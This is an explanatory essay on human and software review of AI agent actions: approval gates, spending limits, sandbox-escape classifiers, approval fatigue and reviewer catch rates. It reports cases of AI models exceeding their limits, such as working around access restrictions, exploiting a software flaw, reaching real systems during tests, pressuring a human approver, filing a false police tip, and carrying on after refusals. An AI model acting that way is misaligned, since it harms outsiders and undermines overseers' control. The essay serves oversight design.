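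Suppose an agent tidying a shared drive has a 0.5% chance of deleting work worth $2,000. Without a backup, the expected loss is $10, so if stopping to ask costs $1, the agent should ask. If a backup can restore 95% of the work and someone always notices the deletion before the backup expires, the expected loss falls to 50 cents and asking is no longer worthwhile. If people notice only half of such deletions in time, u, the expected share of the work restored, falls to 47.5%. The expected loss is then $5.25, and the agent should ask.

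### What software can measure instead

For most actions, nobody knows p or D in advance, so designers rely on what software can check. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by reversibility and by impact, meaning how much damage a wrong action would do. Money, the number of people or systems affected, and access rights are rough measures of impact. Another trigger, used mainly in testing, is whether the agent has left the environment it was supposed to stay in.

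Reversibility depends on whether there is a way to undo an action and how long it remains available. Software can check for a backup, a version history or a refund period, but whether anyone will use them is much harder to check. An agent can also make an action irreversible without meaning to, for instance by deleting old backups to free up space before it deletes the files. Leaks of information are especially hard to reverse, because deleting a leaked password from a web page doesn't delete copies of it elsewhere.

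Money is the easiest to measure, since every payment has an amount. But some costs build up long after the decision. An agent that rents a server at $40 an hour and never shuts it down will have spent $28,800 after 30 days. Other damaging actions, such as deleting a database, cost nothing to carry out.

The number of people or systems affected is the closest substitute for reach. Software can count an email's recipients, the rows a command will change in a database, or the machines that will receive an update. The count will be too low if one item stands for many. A mailing list may be a single address with 50,000 subscribers, so the software has to look up the list's members before counting. Even a correct count can understate the possible harm, because a mistake sent to one recipient can be serious, as with the false payment details described earlier.

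Access rights are the permissions an agent holds, such as whether it can only read a database or also change it. A company can set them before the agent starts work, and security engineers generally advise granting no more than the task needs. But using access rights to trigger review bases the decision on what an agent could do, which may be very different from what it is doing. An agent with full control of a server may spend all day reading logs, and requiring approval for every action would waste a lot of a reviewer's time.

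Agents can also gain access that nobody gave them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or a token, which is a piece of text that works like a password. It also describes a type of case in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. A list of permissions drawn up at the start of the task would not have included either kind of access.

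### When an agent leaves its test environment

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep their actions away from real systems. Leaving the sandbox is a natural trigger for review because a well-behaved agent rarely has a reason to leave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for agents that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs and ends the task without waiting for human approval, then alerts a person to investigate.

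This trigger needs a reliable way to tell whether the agent is acting on a real system, and the agent's own beliefs don't provide one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A gate that relied on the agent to report that it was about to access a real system might never have opened a review. Software that monitors network traffic doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

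Finding such cases afterwards takes a lot of work. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models had done in the tests, and found three of the incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and one of those contained the fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company identified in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken people about 77,000 hours at 30 seconds each. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

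The trigger fails in another way when the tester has allowed internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, deliberately allowed it when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A rule against using the internet would not have suited this test, and a rule against leaving the exercise requires software that can identify which websites and people are part of it.

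### Deny, allow or ask

Huang and Zhou describe the standard approval gate as three checks in a fixed order. The first blocks forbidden actions outright. The second lets through actions on a list of safe ones. The third sends everything else to a person. The order matters when rules overlap. Suppose an agent may edit any file in a project but must never touch the project's password file. The gate protects that file only if it checks the prohibition before the permission.

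The longer the safe list, the fewer questions people have to answer. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and the first two checks settle 95% of them, its user gets 20 questions. If they settle only 70%, the user gets 120 and is more likely to develop approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them. But a longer safe list also lets more harmful actions through.

Coding agents let users choose where to strike this balance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has five permission levels, according to Huang and Zhou. The default requires approval for anything dangerous, and the loosest requires none. OpenAI's Codex CLI has offered a "full-auto" mode that requires far less approval because the agent works inside a sandbox. A sandbox protects only what its configuration covers, so Huang and Zhou go too far when they say it guarantees limited damage. In its own recent tests,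 Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside resources that were off limits, but it did find that models had made use of various configuration mistakes.

Agents that use a web browser need different gates because a click on any website may have serious consequences. In its January 2025 launch post for Operator, a browser agent later merged into ChatGPT, OpenAI described several such gates. The agent was supposed to ask before completing a significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. On particularly sensitive sites, including email and banking, the user had to supervise the agent as it worked. The agent also handed control back to the user to enter passwords and card details.

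These gates require different amounts of the user's attention. A confirmation takes a few seconds, but supervision takes as long as the task, which removes much of the point of delegating it. However, supervision lets the user catch mistakes the agent has missed, whereas a confirmation that the agent must request will fail if the agent doesn't detect that one is needed. The agent can also try to persuade the person who confirms, and KRDO reports that models in the UK institute's tests put pressure on a human approver.

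### Review when code is merged or released

Software development already has amplification points much like those of a social media platform. A programmer or coding agent usually works on a separate copy of the code, where changes affect nobody else. *Merging* adds the changes to the version the whole team uses. *Deployment* puts that version into service for customers. Code-hosting services such as GitHub let a team require approval from one or more people before a merge, and many companies have a second check before deployment.

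This saves a lot of reviewing, because reviewers can skip discarded edits just as they can skip posts that nobody saw. An agent may make 300 edits and run its tests 60 times to produce a 120-line change, and the reviewer reads only those 120 lines.

But merge review covers only the finished code, and the commands the agent ran while working took effect immediately. If the agent had access to the live customer database, one of its 60 test runs could have wiped the database before there was anything to merge. A team that relies on merge review also needs to restrict the agent's access before it starts. The length of a change is also a poor guide to its danger, because a single line may switch off the login check.

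When deployment is gradual, something very like review by reach becomes possible. Suppose a new version of an app has a fault that destroys the saved files of one customer in 500. If all of the app's million customers get the update at once, 2,000 of them lose their files. If 1% get it first, about 20 do, and the company can stop the release when they complain. A gradual release has the same three properties that make views a good trigger for review, since the number of customers on the new version grows step by step, the company can count it, and halting the release protects everyone else. But a fault that stays hidden for a month will still reach everyone if the rollout takes a week.

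### A thousand small payments

The simplest gate on an agent's spending is a limit per purchase. The agent can pay for anything under, say, $100 but has to ask for approval above that. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each makes one $99 purchase, together they spend $99,000 and nobody reviews any of it. If each agent makes ten such purchases a day, the daily total is $990,000.

If 1% of the purchases are mistakes and the agents make them independently, the company can expect to waste about $990 of the $99,000. But agents running on the same model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that every purchase is fine and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. The average loss is still $990, but the company now has a 1% chance of losing the full $99,000, and a limit on each payment does not reduce that risk.

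The remedy is to add up the payments, as a platform can add up views across an account. If the agents share a limit of $5,000, they can make 50 purchases totaling $4,950 before the next one goes to a person for review. That person can see the 50 similar purchases together, which is better evidence than any one of them, and can decide on all the remaining ones at once. Reviewing 1,000 payments separately at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours.

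The shared limit has to work when agents act at the same moment. If 1,000 agents check the total before any of them has paid, each finds that the company has spent nothing and goes ahead. The software must therefore reserve each agent's $99 from the shared budget before the agent pays. Payment systems already do something similar when a hotel puts a hold on a guest's card.

The result also depends on which payments the company adds up. A total for the whole company would stop all 1,000 agents because of a few busy ones, while a total for each agent would miss the case above. A total for each payee would catch a fraudster who tricks every agent into paying $99 to the same account. A fraudster who uses 1,000 accounts would get past it, though the company-wide total would still limit the loss.

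Some harmful combinations of actions can't be caught by adding up a total. One agent may read a confidential customer file and pass a summary to a second agent, which posts it on a public forum, with each agent doing its job. Huang and Zhou note that actions can be safe individually but dangerous together. They recommend layers of containment, starting with limits on what the agent's own process can do and moving outwards to its files, its network connections, the rate at which it can use other services, and its budget. In the forum example, a network rule would help if it stopped any agent that receives customer data from publishing anything outside the company. The rule would also make the second agent less useful, and Huang and Zhou think the central difficulty is finding the tightest limits that still allow the work.

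### Loosening review as a system proves itself

Most of the gates so far judge each action separately. A rule can instead depend on the system's track record. Suppose an AI issues acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

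A post on a social media platform gets more scrutiny as its audience grows, while under this schedule the AI gets less scrutiny as it treats more patients. Both approaches can make sense. Popular posts come from many different people, so reviewers learn little about one post by checking another. The prescriptions all come from one system, so each correct decision is some evidence that the next will be correct too.

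The evidence is limited, however, because a rare fault can easily be absent from a few hundred cases, as in the earlier example of chatbot testers. Even if physicians found no mistakes in 500 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 120 patients in 20,000.

That may be acceptable for acne, particularly if the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. This limit keeps D small, which makes looser review easier to justify. The same schedule would be reckless for blood thinners. The record also covers only one version of the AI, so a substantial update should probably restart the count.

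### The false murder tip

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the Philadelphia police use to collect tips about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including one about a real homicide.

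The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and reported seeing someone who matched the description, on a real street named on the page. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the text and the dates. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content. The police had no way to know that, because nothing in the tip identified it as part of a test.

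The tip's name and contact fields were blank, and the police website marked it as spam. No officer read it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and shut down the test the same day. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called this an "unacceptable" two-month delay. Anthropic said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

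Under the test's rules, Claude was not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". These rules cover access rights, money and, more or less, reversibility, so Anthropic was already using several of the substitutes for reach. The tip broke none of the rules, at least as Claude seems to have understood them.

| Trigger | What it would have measured | Would a person have seen the tip first? |
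|---|---|---|
| Views | At most one police inbox | No |
| Money | $0 | No |
| People or systems affected | One form | No |
| Access rights | None needed, because the form is public | No |
| Reversibility | Police can discard a tip if they know it is false | Only if the rule treats every message to an outsider as irreversible |
| Leaving the test environment | Nothing unusual, because the test used live websites | No |
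| Sending a form to an outside organisation | One submission | Yes |

The last trigger would have caught it, and the review need not take long. If a test runs 10,000 tasks and one in 20 ends with the model submitting a form, a person has 500 submissions to check, which takes about four hours. A narrower rule that covered only police forces, courts, emergency services and government offices would take less time, but it would depend on a complete list of their websites. In a test, the company could also block all submissions, since it doesn't need anyone to receive them. Anthropic has gone further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

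The gate would have to be in the software that sends the form. In a related test, Claude was told to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Novaknown quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude submitted several by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. The model was apparently willing to stop but wrong about which click was the last one. Software that holds every outgoing submission until a person approves it doesn't depend on the model recognizing the final step.

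A running count of submissions might also have helped. Novaknown relays reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. An alert set for, say, the third submission to the same government form would have gone off in August. Whoever investigated might then have looked for similar cases and found the Philadelphia tip weeks earlier.

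A review of old test records eventually found the tip, and the delay was partly due to the order of the review. Anthropic had started in July with its cybersecurity tests, where it expected the most serious problems, and got to "lower-risk" ones like the random web pages last. That order was reasonable, but under any ranking by expected severity, a harmful item in a category that looks safe will wait a long time. If reviewers had also taken a small random sample from every category, they would have checked some of the web page tests from the start.

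Anthropic describes the real-world impact of this and its other cases as minimal, which seems accurate, but that doesn't justify letting the tip go out without review. Had the model entered a plausible name and phone number, the tip might have passed the spam filter and sent detectives looking for an innocent person. Decisions about review have to be based on the damage an action could do, because they are made before anyone knows the outcome.

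### Which parts of review by reach carry over

Agents' actions, like posts, surely vary enormously in how much harm they can do, so it still makes sense to let software handle most of them and save people's time for the few with a large expected loss. It also still makes sense to keep running totals where small effects accumulate, and to monitor a release as it spreads from 1% of customers to all of them.

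Waiting to see how far something spreads before reviewing it does not work for agent actions such as making a payment or filing a police report. Giving low priority to items that reach few people was already doubtful for intimate images, and it fails much more often for agents, because an action's most important effect may be on one person or one machine. A developer is also less able than a platform to notice the harm. A platform hosts the post and receives complaints about it, while the effects of an agent's action may appear only in someone else's records, such as a police spam folder.

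Designers can sometimes make an action reversible, delay it, or limit how many people it reaches at first. Deleted files can go to a bin that empties after 30 days. A company can hold its agents' payments until the end of the day, so that a person sees the total while the payments can still be cancelled. An agent with an email for 50,000 customers can send it to 500 of them and wait two hours before sending the rest, so that a wrong price or a broken link caught in that time reaches only 1% of the list.

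The two-hour wait is useful because it allows time for evidence to arrive in replies and complaints from the first 500 customers. Holding a police tip for two hours produces no new evidence, so somebody has to read it.

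## How well people review agent actions

A reviewer at an approval gate may still approve a harmful action, so how much the gate helps depends on the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of harmful requests the reviewer refuses. Requiring approval for more actions gives the reviewer more chances to stop a mistake, but it also causes approval fatigue, which may lower the catch rate.

### Five requests or five hundred

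Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day. Five of them, such as changes to a live database, each have a 10% chance of doing harm. The other 495 are routine edits with a 0.1% chance each. On average, each group includes about 0.5 harmful actions a day.

| Requests reviewed | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped per day | Harmful actions let through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five riskiest | 90% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
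| All 500 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| All 500 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| All 500 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A reviewer who sees only the five and catches 90% of the harmful ones does better than one who sees all 500 and catches 30%. Reviewing everything wins only if the catch rate across all 500 stays above about 45%. That is half of 90%, because the five risky actions carry half of the expected harm. In general, a short list is better if

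catch rate on the short list × the list's share of expected harm > catch rate when reviewing everything

If reviewers catch 90% of the harm in a short list but only 30% when they review everything, the list has to contain more than a third of the expected harm to be the better choice. If software picked five actions at random, the list would contain only about 1% of it, and a tired review of everything would stop far more. The other 495 actions go unreviewed, and nearly all the harm that gets through comes from them. Backups and spending limits have to deal with that harm.

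Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, starts from a similar comparison of five and 500 requests and adds a model of how a reviewer tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C requests, then gets two percentage points worse with each further request, down to a floor of 20%:

catch rate at request n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, the catch rate is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scored each action's risk, and software allowed those with low scores and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer.

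When more actions go to the reviewer, the software wrongly allows fewer dangerous ones, but the reviewer tires and wrongly approves more. With C at 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending everything let 57% through. With C at 50, the best policy sent 72% for review and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when everything was sent. In this model, reviewing harmless requests leads to more wrong approvals because each one pushes the dangerous requests behind it further into the period when the reviewer is tired.

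Turan says this result comes from a model, not a human study. It follows from the assumption that reviewers get steadily worse, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break. The 64% figure is not a target for real systems, because Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions, about two-thirds, as needing approval or blocking. Where dangerous actions are rare, the best share to send for review is probably much lower.

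People can disagree even about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles, and it rated 45 of them safe in the "cautious" role and 87 in the "pragmatic" role.

### Testing people with more requests and fewer

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

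These figures support the assumption that reviewers get worse, but not the one that they start out reliable. If reviewers in the earlier example caught 17% of the harmful actions on the short list and 5% when reviewing everything, the short list would stop 0.085 harmful actions a day and full review about 0.05. The short list would still do better, but it would stop less than a tenth of the harmful actions.

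The testers' own files were not at risk, and some testers may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. People who had already answered 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster. The catch rate on a developer's own project could be a good deal higher.

Asking people fewer questions did not help in the experiment reported in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

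One group reviewed all 18 actions. For another group, software allowed eight of the required actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. Although this selection was close to ideal, the second group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% in the first group.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They received about 11 requests each and blocked only 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked about overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds of them, compared with 40% among people whose approval was required for every action. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't confirm that. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random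 assignment.

The session took about 11 minutes, so people had little time to tire, and a shorter list would have done little to keep them attentive. Overreach is also a loose measure of harm. In the group that approved everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The experiment suggests that cutting requests helps only when there were too many of them, but it doesn't refute Turan's model.

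### Approving things all day

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier company article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which is more informative. Many of those rejections are probably requests for changes, but they suggest that people do read the plans, which describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do.

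*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

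People ration their attention sensibly to some extent. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But these are self-reports, and people who skim may well believe they read carefully. Salerno and colleagues also warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Software that learns what to allow from a user's past approvals will also learn from those the user gave when tired.

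Refusing a request may not be enough to control what an agent does either. After one interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, the agent stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. The researchers suggest that tools let users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

Some people respond to all the prompts by switching them off. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access, including some that describe a weakness but no actual harm. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would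 do, and six of these involved both problems.

In most of the 105 cases, the person never looked at the request, rather than looking and misjudging it. The agent's model contributed to the failure in 168 of the 290 reports and the software around it in 218, so better reviewers could not have prevented every failure. Public reports over-represent dramatic failures, and they can't show how often approval works, because nobody files a report when an approval prompt stops a bad command.

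People can keep supervising an agent after they switch off approval prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarises a company study from February 2026. As users gained experience, the share who let Claude Code act without individual approvals rose from about 20% to over 40%. They also interrupted it more often, with the rate rising from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise edits that they can undo, but interrupting the agent after it has leaked a password or deleted a database is too late to prevent the harm.

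### Software as the first reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Fixed rules let the safest actions through, and a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow the rest. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Users therefore get few requests, and most come after the classifier has blocked something.

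In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused just six of the 116 it allowed. Using both reviewers would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%, so the people added almost nothing as a second check. Anthropic published further error rates for the version it launched earlier in the year.

| What the classifier judged | Number of actions | Errors |
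|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions during work by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% wrongly allowed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% wrongly allowed |

The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from mistakes that agents made in real work. It is also the least certain, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code has not agreed to let it erase the code's history.

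Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do riskier work. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that rarely stop to ask are more useful to its customers.

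Even so, the evidence is fairly strong that a good classifier does better than a person who clicks through prompts. It doesn't show that a classifier does better than a person who examines each action, and Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Careful human review is therefore best kept for a small number of actions, as in the example of the five risky requests, and it will work only if the person examines each one.

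### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created an order for $444 billion. Much like an approval gate, the bank's software prompted a person to confirm a large action before it went ahead, though no AI agent was involved.

*Final Notice* (2024), published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a trader whose order triggered a pop-up listing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the "soft" warnings at once, which the system allowed. "Hard" blocks, which no trader can override, stopped $248 billion of the order. A second box then showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

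Over the next 14 minutes the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares, while several European indices briefly fell. The error cost the bank $48 million. Two UK regulators later fined it a total of about £61.6 million for the weak controls behind the incident and other failings.

Carelessness only partly explains the mistake. Because a price feed was down, the only figure the trader checked for the order's value was −58,000,000, which seemed to confirm the intended size. The warning about the order's total value also lacked an amount because of missing data, and the trader would have had to pick out the important warnings from about 40 screens of text. The second box did show the right total, but the trader approved it anyway, so clear information at the last step was not enough to prevent the mistake.

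The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, criticises pop-ups that traders could easily "click through". Both regulators also blame the lack of a hard limit on an order's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. That is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so the limit would have allowed the intended trade but cancelled the entire mistaken order. An agent's payments could have a similar limit, set so high that only a blunder would reach it.

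Extra people watching the trades did not help either. The team that normally monitored the trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it failed to escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Software filtered out most of the alerts meant for another team. That team sent an email roughly 20 minutes after the order was cancelled, and the trader had already found the mistake by then.

### When the reviewer can't judge the action

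*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is no safeguard unless that person can judge what the agent is doing. It also argues that working with agents makes people worse at judging. A developer who approves code all day writes less of it, and gradually loses the skill and the knowledge of the project needed to spot an error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators get less practice at handling a machine's rare failures as the machine does more of the work.

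The paper also argues that careless approvals could make the agents worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, whether or not the plans are right. The paper argues largely from earlier research on automation. It does not measure how fast developers lose their skills or test its remedies on people who supervise agents.

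One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to treat search results with some caution. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts once the user agrees, so the user has to follow a many-step plan as it unfolds. They also say better tools are necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can be wrong or inspire too much trust, and no display will help someone who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work.

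#### Showing effects instead of commands

Suppose a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a report, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the permission request doesn't show what the report contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on cases like this one. Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions using one kind of prompt, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

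| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

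Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the action's effect seemed to help further, but with so few participants, that difference could be due to chance. People also had good reason to be suspicious, because half the requests were harmful. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary work, so people may click through a detailed prompt as reflexively as a short one.

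Better prompts also take longer to read, which matters if actions go ahead whenever the reviewer runs out of time. At the median speeds, a reviewer can handle about 220 short prompts an hour, or 108 that explain the effect. If one request in 100 is harmful and the reviewer never tires, they would stop about 1.0 harmful action an hour with the short prompts and about 0.8 with the longer ones. Explaining effects therefore helps most when software has already cut the number of requests to what a person can read.

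YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, avoids many permission prompts by letting the agent change files provisionally. It lists the files the agent has altered or deleted, and the user then accepts or rejects the changes. The system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often.

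The researchers also set 11 tasks in which a routine command had destructive side effects. In eight, Claude Code saw the list of changed files and reversed the damage itself. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, though the user could still have rejected them. Software played the user, so the tests can't show whether a person would have noticed the damage. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to spot in a short list than among thousands of changes.

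#### Independent reviewers

Citigroup's trader was checking their own order, and a developer who approves an agent's work usually wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers should not benefit from approving an action. In principle, a second reviewer can help a lot. If two people each catch half of the harmful actions and make their mistakes independently, together they catch 75%. But if both rely on the same misleading screen, the second may catch nothing the first missed.

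Reviewers also need some independence from the agent. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations can't influence its decision. A human reviewer could likewise judge an action before reading the agent's reasons for it. This would take longer, and the reviewer would sometimes refuse an action that the explanation would have justified.

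#### Time to review

People in a hurry will approve actions without reading them, however good the approval prompt is. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything". Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and an end to productivity targets that penalize careful reviewers. They also suggest grouping related actions so that reviewers can judge a finished piece of work instead of many fragments.

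A company can work out how many requests a gate should send to reviewers based on how much review time it is willing to pay for. If a proper check takes five minutes and someone can review attentively for two hours a day, that person can handle 24 requests a day. If an agent generates 100 a day, the company needs more reviewers, a stricter automatic filter or tighter limits on the agent. Otherwise the reviewer will have just over a minute for each check.

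To find out whether reviewers are still paying attention, a company can plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss planted errors, and acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. Estimating one person's catch rate also requires a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%.
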